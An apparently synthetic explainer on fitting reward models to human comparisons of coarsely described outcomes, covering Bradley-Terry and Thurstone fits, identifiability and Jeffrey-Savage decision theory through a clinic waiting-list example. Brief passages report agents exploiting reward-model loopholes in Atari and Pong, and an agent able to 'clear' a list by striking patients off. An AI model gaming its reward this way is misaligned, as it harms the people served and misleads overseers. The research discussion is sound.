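# Reward learning from human judgements of coarsely described outcomes

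## What raters judge and what the agent knows

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods for giving an AI system a goal that nobody has written down. People compare pairs of outcomes and pick the better one in each. Engineers fit a scoring function to those choices, and the system learns to act so that its results score well. The approach suits tasks where people can compare outcomes more easily than they can specify a goal, which is how *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) explains its appeal to early researchers. It has since become a standard stage in training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first train the model to imitate good answers, then fit a scoring function to people's rankings of its outputs, then train the model further to score well. Some newer methods skip the scoring function and train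 the language model directly on people's choices.

The rater is the person, or sometimes the AI model, that chooses between outcomes. Raters usually see only a sentence about an outcome, a summary, a log or a short video clip. The system that acts on their choices may work from a far more detailed picture of the world, in which one sentence can describe many different situations, some good and some terrible.

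### The parts of the arrangement

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) describes a general approach that separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The "what" is learned by a reward model, a function fitted to raters' judgements that gives each outcome a score. The "how" is learned by an agent, a system that takes actions and receives observations at each step.

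The agent learns by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its policy (the rule for choosing its next action from what has happened so far) to maximize the total reward. The reward model produces these rewards, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer writes the rule that produces them, as with the score in a video game.

The total reward over a whole course of events, or trajectory, is the return. Many methods count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

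G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum, so rewards of 1, 2 and 3 give 6. With γ = 0.9 they give 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent can only aim at the return it expects on average. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines the aim of reinforcement learning as a policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

Many agents also have a world model, a learned model of what states exist and how actions change them. A detailed state is one complete possibility as the world model represents it. An agent with a world model can plan by predicting the results of candidate actions, scoring those results with the reward model, and taking the actions whose results score highest.

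The agent learns its goal from a comparatively small number of human choices, but its world model comes almost entirely from large amounts of observation. A choice between two options carries little information about how the world works. *RENEW* (2026) tested whether pairwise preferences could be the only training signal for a world model. They could, but in a simple, idealised setting the model needed around a million preference labels to match the error achieved with a thousand recorded transitions (a transition being a state, an action and the state that followed). Preferences were more useful for correcting world models that had already had ordinary training, where 1,600 labels were enough to reduce errors.

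### One label, many states

An outcome here is what happens in the world as a result of the agent's behaviour. (In work on language models, the word often means the final answer to a test question instead.) A description is whatever the rater sees of the outcome. We can treat description as a function d that gives each detailed state s one label, d(s). Many detailed states can share a label, and a rater who sees only the label cannot tell them apart. A description is coarser when more states share a label.

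Even in a small world, one label can cover a huge number of detailed states. For example, a world model of a clinic with a hundred people on its waiting list might record only whether each person has been treated, has been struck off the list untreated, or is still waiting. That makes 3¹⁰⁰ detailed states, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The label "The clinic's waiting list is cleared" fits all 2¹⁰⁰ states in which nobody is waiting, which is more than 10³⁰. These include both the state in which the clinic has treated everybody and the state in which it has struck everybody off untreated.

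Those two extremes, together with one modest success, are enough to work with:

| Detailed state | What the rater sees | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic has treated everyone on the list | "The clinic's waiting list is cleared" | 10 |
| The clinic has struck everyone off, untreated | "The clinic's waiting list is cleared" | −20 |
| The clinic has treated half the patients; the rest still wait | "The list is halved" | 5 |

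The numbers are invented. Each represents how good the rater would judge the whole course of events to be if they could see all of it, so it serves as a true return. Lambert complains in *The Nature of Preferences* that papers on RLHF use "value" for both a numerical estimate of future reward and a moral principle, often without distinguishing the two. In the table, "value" means only how good a state is.

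Most raters would presumably say that a cleared list is better than a halved one. That answer is right by a margin of 5 if the clinic treated its patients, but wrong by 25 if it struck them off the list. The recorded answer is the same in both cases, and the raters make no error of judgement in either.

Using the function d also assumes that someone can inspect a detailed state and tell whether the list is cleared. This is easy in a toy model with one recorded fact per patient, but hard in a learned world model, whose internal variables need not correspond to any human concept. Alignment researchers call this difficulty the pointers problem.

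### Why judge outcomes at all

A person who teaches an agent by demonstrating the task, or by grading its actions one at a time, has to know roughly what the best behaviour is. They also have to solve the credit assignment problem of reinforcement learning, which means working out which moves won a game of Go or which joystick movements raised the score. A rater who judges outcomes leaves that problem to the agent, so someone who can tell a won game from a lost one can, in principle, train a player stronger than themselves.

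Leike and colleagues based their programme on the assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Easier could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They did not present the assumption as proven, and they said the programme might fail. They supported it with an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They noted an exception for outcomes that are only a yes or no, where judging the answer can be as hard as producing it, though also asking for an explanation tends to make judging easier again.

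The analogy holds only if the checker is given the whole trip. A checker given only the sentence "this network has a round trip" would have to look for a trip to confirm it. "The waiting list is cleared" is a similar sentence, because it is nearly a yes-or-no answer and leaves out the treatment records that would justify it. So the assumption may well be true of outcomes and still give little support to judgements of one-line reports about them.

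For some tasks the gap hardly arises. In Lambert's example, someone asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no answer key, so a human choice is about the best signal available. The rater reads every word of both poems before choosing. But an agent that runs a clinic's bookings or a company's network produces results that no rater could take in at one sitting.

Leike and colleagues anticipated this problem, and listed machine code, a folded protein and the delayed effects of a new gene in an ecosystem as outcomes that people cannot evaluate unaided. They proposed training simpler agents to help with the judging. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, an assistant would extract the plot, check the spelling and summarise how the characters develop, so that the user could judge the book without reading all of it. They expected people's contribution to become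 "increasingly coarse-grained" as such helpers took over more of the work. They also warned that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the outcome, the agent trained on it might push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. On their account, people would judge difficult tasks largely through coarse descriptions, and giving raters more resources would not remove the need for such descriptions.

### How much would a rater have to see?

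A well-known thought experiment goes to the opposite extreme. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) explains preferences by imagining a person who watches "two movies, each describing in sufficient detail and breadth a future life". Each film amounts to a virtual experience of a life the viewer might lead, and afterwards the viewer can say which they prefer, or that they are indifferent. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. In the later essay, Russell described them more technically as preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each.

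The films define what a preference is, but they are an impractical way to collect preferences, and the definition depends on what counts as "sufficient" detail. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a forum post by a newcomer to the subject, points out that neither a person nor any foreseeable computer could compare lives in full physical detail, so somebody has to abstract, and it is unclear where the abstraction should start. A film of the clinic that followed each patient home would show whether patients had been treated or struck off, but one extra clause in the description would show the same thing, and hours of footage of the waiting-room walls would not help. Sufficient detail therefore has to mean the details that would change the choice, and whoever writes the description needs some idea beforehand of what those are.

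Some critics trace the problem to the reliance on preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and that a bare ranking loses the "thick semantic content" of those values. They add that some values may have no common scale. They think reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another, and that AI systems should otherwise follow normative standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, makes a related complaint from Kantian premises. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment out of fear while knowing it would do them good. A machine that models people as satisfying preferences over future lives might conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment,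 and manoeuvre them into it. Wright thinks the machine should respect the refusal before helping with the fear.

Russell partly answers these worries in a reply that Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*. He says that no one he knows of in the field wants to install one universal set of values. He would have machines predict which life each person would prefer and treat those predictions as uncertain. This addresses the worry about whose values count, but it does less to address the worry that a ranking records too little of anyone's values.

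The objection applies to the clinic manager, who prefers a cleared list because treatment makes sick people better. The comparison records the manager's choice but not the reason for it. If the manager could have given the reason too, it would have ruled out striking patients off, even if the manager had never thought of that possibility. Some recent designs do collect reasons. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people compare short sequences of states and actions generated by a world model and add safety justifications, which the researchers build into the labels used to fit the reward model. The table of values also relies on a disputed assumption, since it puts treating patients and abandoning them on a single scale, at 10 and −20. A doctor might say that abandoning patients is a breach of duty and can't be weighed against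 anything else. The single scale is probably tolerable for a narrow question about one waiting list, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for such cases.

Even if we grant the scale, the manager's answer, "cleared is better than halved", is far from an instruction that an agent can safely follow. We still need to know how to turn many such answers into numerical scores, and what a score for "cleared" implies about the state in which the clinic treated its patients and the state in which it struck them off. We also need to know when a description is detailed enough for an agent to act on the rater's choice.

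## Fitting a reward model to comparisons of described outcomes

A rater's answer is a single choice, but an agent needs a score for every outcome it might bring about. Engineers therefore assume a rule that links scores to choices, then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

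### The fit, step by step

The steps have changed little since Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked them out for deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Engineers first decide which pairs of outcomes to show, because showing every pair soon becomes impractical. For example, 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most, but they found that this made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues went back to picking clips at random in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

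The pairs also have to connect all the outcomes, directly or indirectly. If raters compare clinic outcomes only with other clinic outcomes, and school outcomes only with other school outcomes, their answers don't show how a clinic outcome ranks against a school outcome. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the exact condition for a finite list of items. Each recorded choice gives an arrow from the loser to the winner. The data determine the scores, apart from a constant added to all of them, if following the arrows can lead from any item to any other.

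The rater then picks one option, calls the two equally good, or says they can't be compared. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each option and threw out the pairs raters couldn't compare.

The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outcomes, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. For a video clip, r is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step of the clip. Now suppose that 97 of 100 raters prefer "The clinic's waiting list is cleared" to "The list is halved". Solving the formula for the difference gives

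r(cleared) − r(halved) = ln(97/3) ≈ 3.5

With one pair, that is the whole calculation. With thousands of overlapping pairs, and a neural network that must also score outcomes nobody has compared, engineers use gradient descent to reduce a cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer a rater actually chose. Writing z for the difference in scores and σ(z) for 1/(1 + e^−z), the loss for the clinic pair is

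loss(z) = −0.97 ln σ(z) − 0.03 ln(1 − σ(z))

The loss falls from 0.693 at z = 0 to 0.135 at z = 3.5. It rises to 0.157 at z = 5 because the model now gives too little probability to the votes of the three raters who disagreed. The slope of the loss is σ(z) − 0.97, the predicted share of votes for "cleared" minus the actual share. Training therefore widens the gap between the scores when the model predicts too few votes for "cleared" and narrows it when the model predicts too many. In a neural network, training uses the same error to adjust weights that many outcomes share, so an answer about one outcome also changes the scores of similar ones.

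If all 100 raters had agreed, the slope would never reach zero and the gap would grow without limit. Engineers prevent this with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even on easy pairs. This assumption caps the predicted share of votes at 95%, so with our 97 votes the gap would again grow without limit. The assumption also affects the size of the gap when the vote share is below the cap. If 90 of 100 raters had preferred "cleared", the plain formula would give a gap of 2.2 and the adjusted one a gap of 2.8.

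Finally, engineers check the model on pairs held out of training. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the data for each of their models and tuned the regularisation until the loss on those pairs was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. A simpler check is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the chosen option the higher score.

### Scores with a spread

An older rule, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, treats the utility of an outcome as something that varies from one judgement to the next. Each outcome has a normal distribution of utilities, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chooser picks whichever option has the higher utility on the day. The probability of preferring A is then

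P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that the two rules belong to one family and differ in their noise. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's rule. Noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, gives the logistic formula of Bradley and Terry.

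For the model to predict 97 votes in 100, the fraction inside Φ has to be 1.88. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, their means differ by 2.7. If the standard deviation is 3 for "cleared" and 1 for "halved", the means differ by 5.9. One pair is not enough to tell which is right. More pairs narrow the possibilities, but Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged.

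The extra parameter is useful, though, when raters split 50–50. The Bradley-Terry model can only give the two options equal scores, whether everyone is indifferent or two camps disagree strongly. A Thurstone model can record a wide spread. To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the low one 97.7% of the time and the high one 84.1% of the time. Its mean must then be two standard deviations above 0 and one above 1, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. In their experiments, the extra labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, and the method outperformed the competing methods on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. Fang and colleagues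 say that most RLHF that uses a reward model still assumes Bradley-Terry.

### Ratings in place of comparisons

A comparison also can't show that both options are bad. A rater who has to choose between two ruined clinics can at best call them equal. This is partly why Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, prefer ordinal ratings. In their method, R4, the rater judges each course of events separately and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good".

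To fit the reward model, R4 draws one example from each class, adds up the predicted rewards for each example, and ranks the totals. The loss is the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. If three examples are rated 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training, so R4 uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly with the totals.

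Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that give every higher-rated example a higher return than every lower-rated one. The proof assumes that raters make no mistakes, that the model can represent the true reward function, and that the soft ranks are close to the real ones. In simulated tests on six control tasks, agents trained with R4 learned faster than those trained with any of four rival methods on three of the tasks, and reached higher final returns on four of them. Eight people then gave 100 ratings each on one or both of two robot tasks. They used anywhere from 4 to 12 rating classes, yet R4 did better than an earlier rating method. The participants put their workload at about 2 on a scale of 1 to 7.

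The study is small, with only eight people, and R4 uses only part of the information in their ratings. The loss treats "bad" only as a position in an order, so the fitted scores still have no zero point, and the distance between "neutral" and "good" is not determined.

### What unlimited answers would settle

Suppose that money and patience were no object, and that raters could see everything that matters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an infinite number of comparisons would then reveal. They assume that a rater who compares two trajectories A and B, with true returns G(A) and G(B), prefers A with probability σ(β(G(A) − G(B))). Here β is a positive number that measures how reliable the rater is. If every pair gets endless answers, we know each probability P exactly, and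 can work backwards:

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P))

The answers determine every trajectory's return relative to any chosen reference trajectory, so they fix the returns up to an additive constant. If β is unknown, the scale of the returns is also undetermined. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that the comparisons determine the best policy, since adding the same amount to every return never changes which policy has the highest expected return.

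The reward at each step is less certain. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along a whole trajectory the middle terms cancel, so if Φ equals k at every starting state, every return falls by k and no comparison changes. One reward model might assign reward to the clinic for booking appointments, and another for treating patients, with no difference in the totals. This does no harm if the agent only has to find the best policy in the same environment.

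The calculation needs raters to make mistakes, because perfectly consistent answers show only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are. Suppose every rater always prefers a cleared list to a halved one, and a halved list to an unchanged one. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 fit these answers, but so do 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. An agent needs to know which scores are right whenever its actions have uncertain results. For example, it might have to choose between halving the list for certain and a plan with an even chance of clearing it or leaving it unchanged. The risky plan is worth 5 on average under all three sets of scores, so the safe plan is better if a halved list scores 9 and worse if it scores 1.

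Noisy answers reveal the distances because people disagree more about close calls. A 60–40 split implies a gap of 0.4, and a 97–3 split implies a gap of 3.5. Skalse and colleagues warn that this method depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on having unlimited data. With only 100 raters, a couple of votes can change the estimate considerably. If two of our 97 raters in the majority had changed their minds, the estimated gap would have been 2.9. If two of the three dissenters had joined the majority, it would have been 4.6.

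Asking raters about lotteries avoids relying on their mistakes. A rater who says whether a guaranteed halving of the list is better than an even chance of clearing it or leaving it unchanged gives direct evidence about the distances between returns. Enough such answers, even error-free ones, fix the returns up to a constant and a choice of unit. This fits Russell's use of lotteries to define preferences, though raters would have to weigh probabilities as well as outcomes.

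Real data also violate some of the assumptions. Datasets pool answers from people who had different contexts in mind, and raters may not judge an unfinished clip by the reward earned within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes alternative choice rules to address this second problem. Most importantly, the result assumes that raters see the trajectories themselves, whereas the clinic's raters see one sentence.

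### People comparing video clips

Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments before large language models, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. They used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true reward from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

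On the robotics tasks, 700 human answers were enough for the method to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The games were harder. With 5,500 human answers, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but in Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, by answering 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour.

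The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because nobody can see a torque in a video clip. The change made the test of the method fair by taking out of the true reward something the raters couldn't judge. This matters for coarse descriptions because someone who owned a real robot might still care about the forces on its joints.

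They also found that when they collected all the answers at the start of training, the reward model covered only the play that the untrained agent had produced. In Pong, this sometimes led to an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Ibarz and colleagues used the same loss the following year, with up to 6,800 labels and some demonstrations by an expert player. They saw a similar problem when they froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three of the nine games, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. Collecting new answers during training largely prevented this, because raters could mark down the bad behaviour once it appeared.

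In RLHF for language models, raters compare pieces of text instead of clips, but the Bradley-Terry rule and the cross-entropy loss have stayed.

### Language models comparing sentences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used comparisons to measure what language models themselves prefer, so the models were the raters. The outcomes were 500 short texts, most of them a single sentence, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". For each pair, the researchers asked 23 models which implied state of the world they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B".

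They fitted Thurstone utilities to the answers. After a first random batch of pairs, they kept choosing pairs whose fitted means were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They also asked every question in both orders. Some models with no clear preference answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Averaging over the two orders turned these answers into an even split and markedly improved the fit to held-out answers.

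Larger models were more consistent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and they drew strong conclusions from the utilities. For instance, they calculated that the utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

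They also offered some evidence that the utilities guide decisions. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a certain museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These questions gave the models more freedom in how to answer than the "A" or "B" questions did, but the models were still only stating a preference, and nothing else depended on their answers.

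### Testing whether the scores predict behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, began a harder test by repeating the measurement on seven language models and four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting various policies. This gave 28 fits, each covering between 136 and 168 outcomes. Accuracy on the 5% of pairs held out from each fit averaged 0.944, with a low of 0.889. As expected, saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

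The researchers then gave the same models four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, they made pairs of prompts that differed only in the promised outcome, with one from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

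If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better essays when offered the prize with the higher utility. Essays written for that prize won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. No combination of model and task showed a reliable effect, and larger gaps in utility made no reliable difference. Letting the models reason before writing did not help.

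A null result like this could mean that the models always write as well as they can, or that the judges can't tell good work from bad. Zhou and Ackerman checked for both. Texts written with a direct appeal to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the decided comparisons against texts written without it. Prompts that called the model "world-class" at the task had a win rate of 61.2% against prompts that called it "skilled". Harmful prizes made the writing worse. So the models could vary the quality of their work, the judges could detect the difference, and the text about the prize could have an effect.

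The experiment measured only effort, and a model that doesn't work harder for an outcome might still choose an action that leads directly to it. The researchers also didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost. Still, the 28 fits alone would have given good reason to expect an effect, and the researchers found none.

The held-out pairs contain the same descriptions as the training pairs in new combinations, so high held-out accuracy shows only that one set of scores can account for the rater's choices among those descriptions. Zhou and Ackerman found that such scores can fail to predict how the rater behaves elsewhere. The scores can also fail to match the states behind the descriptions. The fitted gap between "cleared" and "halved" is 3.5 whether the clinic treated its patients or struck them off, and the loss and held-out accuracy are also the same, so even a perfect fit would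 be no evidence of which had happened.

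## What a judgement of a coarse outcome says about the detailed states

Raters who preferred "The clinic's waiting list is cleared" to "The list is halved" had to form some view of what had probably happened to the patients. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out how such views enter a judgement, and his theory lets us calculate what a preference between two descriptions implies about the detailed states they cover.

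### The value of a description

Jeffrey's theory is about propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. We can treat a proposition as the set of all the possible worlds in which it is true, so a description is a proposition that covers many detailed states. Its value is the average value of those states, with each state weighted by its probability given that the description is true:

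V(D) = Σ P(s | D) × V(s)

The probabilities P(s | D) are the rater's belief about what lies behind the description.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the conditions on preferences from which the formula follows. Under the most distinctive condition, Averaging, if two propositions can't both be true, then "one or the other" can't be better than both or worse than both. Leaving aside mixed cases, "cleared" means that the clinic either treated everyone (worth 10) or struck everyone off (worth −20), so the value of "cleared" must lie between −20 and 10.

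Another condition, Impartiality, makes the position within that range depend on probability. Suppose a rater is indifferent between states p and q, and prefers a third state r to both. If the rater is also indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", they must think p and q equally likely. Otherwise they would favour the option containing the less likely of the two, because it gives r a better chance. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whichever r we use. Jeffrey admitted that the axiom "is there because we need it". The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 that people choose as if averaging in Jeffrey's way if they meet these conditions and their preferences are complete, transitive and continuous over a rich enough set of propositions.

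A rater who is 95% sure that the clinic treated its patients therefore values "cleared" at

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5

This is 3.5 more than the value of "halved", which is 5. The Bradley-Terry model fitted the same gap to 97 votes out of 100, so a hundred raters with this belief would produce the sort of data we started with.

Now suppose the agent's world model, which has learned from far more evidence about clinics, makes treatment only 50% likely. The same formula gives

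0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

and "cleared" is now 10 worse than "halved". Nobody's values have changed. The rater and the agent put the same numbers on all three detailed states and differ only about how likely treatment is, and the ranking reverses once that probability falls below five-sixths. An agent that took the score of 8.5 at face value would clear the list and expect to gain 3.5, although its own world model, combined with the rater's own values, implies a loss of 10.

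We can infer much less from the rater's choice alone than from the score. By Averaging, a preference for "cleared" over "halved" implies that at least one state under "cleared" is better than at least one state under "halved", but we can't tell which states these are. No state under "cleared" is itself worth 8.5.

The probabilities also depend on how the description came to be true. Jeffrey thought of V(D) as news value, or how welcome it would be to learn that D is true. A rater who hears that a list has been cleared may reasonably think of how clinics usually clear lists. An agent deciding whether to clear one needs the probabilities that follow from its own plan, and it may be able to choose which of the unseen states comes about. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities an agent should use. Evidential theorists use the probability of each result given the news that the agent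 has acted, and causal theorists use the probability that the action would bring the result about. But both camps can write their rule as an average of Jeffrey's form, as the philosopher James Joyce shows in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000).

### Small worlds and grand worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage had already studied what happens when people reason with coarse outcomes. *Making decisions in large worlds* says he explained the issue with two proverbs. In a small world you can always "look before you leap", but in a large one you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. Savage developed his theory for small worlds and called it "preposterous" to treat every world as small.

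He also used the term "grand world" for a decision problem that specifies every eventuality that might matter to the choice. As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, a small-world problem groups those eventualities into a few coarse outcomes. The raters' two sentences about the waiting list describe a very small world. The agent's world model is much grander, though it also leaves things out.

According to Joyce, as Thoma reports, lumping is reasonable when the person is justified in believing that the small-world problem has the same solution as the grand-world one. Jeffrey's formula can meet this condition because it has what Joyce calls partition invariance, which means that a description gets the same value however we divide it up. For example, suppose the clinic's own staff clear the list 80% of the time and always treat the patients, while a contractor clears it the other 20% of the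 time and treats them only 75% of the time. "Cleared by staff" is then worth 10, and "cleared by the contractor" is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 2.5. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 8.5, as before.

A coarse calculation and a fine one agree as long as each coarse value is an average of the fine values, weighted by the same probabilities. In the clinic, the rater averaged with one set of probabilities and the agent plans with another. Partition invariance doesn't resolve this mismatch, because it concerns a single set of beliefs.

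Savage found a further difficulty for anyone who tries to infer beliefs from choices between coarse outcomes. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he asked when a small world would reproduce the values and beliefs a person has in the grand world. If the small world satisfies his axioms, the utilities always carry over, but the probabilities may not.

Suppose a clinic manager thinks a hard winter and a mild one are equally likely, and values a cleared list over a halved one by 6 in a hard winter and by 2 in a mild one. We offer the manager bets that yield "cleared" in one kind of winter and "halved" in the other. By Savage's formula, the manager will bet like someone who thinks a hard winter is 75% likely, since 6 is three-quarters of 6 + 2. The outcomes are too coarse to show that clearing the list matters more in a hard winter, so the extra value looks like extra probability. Savage called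 a small world with this fault a pseudo-microcosm. He thought there was only a remote chance of being misled by one, but he couldn't find a practical test for it and considered this "ground for caution".

### Raters who dislike risk

Averaging also assumes that a rater judges a gamble only by its expected value. Many people also seem to care about risk. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility.

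The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows both. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome and add each possible gain in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. For a risk-averse person, r(p) is less than p, and Buchak's running example is r(p) = p².

This theory is not partition invariant, as Thoma and Weisberg (2017) show in *Risk writ large*. Their example is a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. If we first group 0 and 1 together, that group has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4, and the whole gamble is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Ordinary expected utility is 1 with or without the grouping.

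The discrepancy can change a decision. Suppose a clinic rater has r(p) = p² and is 95% sure of treatment, and the agent fully shares that belief. The rater then values "cleared" at −20 + 0.95² × 30, or about 7.1. If we combine the scores of the two labels, a plan with an even chance of ending in "cleared" or "halved" is worth 5 + 0.5² × 2.1, or about 5.5, which is better than halving the list for certain. If we work from the detailed states, the same plan is worth −20 + 0.975² × 25 + 0.475² × 5, or about 4.9, which is worse. With a risk-averse rater, then, a correct score for each label isn't enough to evaluate a plan that might lead to either.

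Philosophers disagree about whether rational people can be risk-averse in this way. Buchak accepts that the theory applies only to outcomes described in full. Thoma and Weisberg reply that a "certain" million is then a gamble too, because the rest of a person's life could still go well or badly. They replaced each prize with a bell-shaped spread of possible lives whose standard deviation was a fifth of the utility gained from $1 million. Under the theory, the gamble then scored higher than the "certain" million, by 0.900 to 0.887, so the theory no longer matched the preferences it was supposed to explain. Buchak answered in *Replies to Commentators* (2017) that the theory still captures the reasoning people apply to the simple, idealised version of the choice.

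In *Risk aversion and the long run* (2019), Thoma argues that risk-weighted theory leads to roughly the same choices as expected utility for someone who evaluates whole courses of action, as a return does. If so, the exception matters less for agents that act over long periods. But the Allais choices are common, and raters who judge one-line descriptions probably think in small-world terms.

### Complete outcomes, or none

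Savage's and Jeffrey's theories differ on what a rater values. In Savage's theory, value belongs to complete outcomes, which must include everything that affects how good they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of choosing between lemonade and cocoa. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade this weekend" isn't a proper outcome. It must also specify the weather, as in "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". By the same standard, "The waiting list is cleared" isn't a proper outcome either.

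The advantage of complete outcomes is that, by Savage's theorem, preferences that satisfy his axioms determine a single set of probabilities, and utilities that are fixed apart from their zero and unit. This separates a person's beliefs from their desires, which an engineer would want when a rater's beliefs may be mistaken.

The drawback is that people must have preferences over every act, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including absurd ones. One such act would produce "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Another, which Thoma mentions, would make a person very happy even if the apocalypse came tomorrow. The more detailed the outcomes, the more of these impossible acts there are. Later work has reduced the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu obtained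 essentially Savage's result in 2018 with only two constant acts (acts that each have a single outcome in every state). Defenders of complete outcomes can add that nobody has to picture them one by one, just as we can reason about the average height of a population without picturing each person.

On the Jeffrey-Bolker view there are no complete outcomes. Every proposition can be divided further, if only by whether some coin lands heads, and the value of each part is itself an average. This is much closer to what raters do. They can judge "cleared" without a final list of everything that matters, and can revise the judgement later by splitting the description and valuing the parts. They also don't have to rank things they consider impossible.

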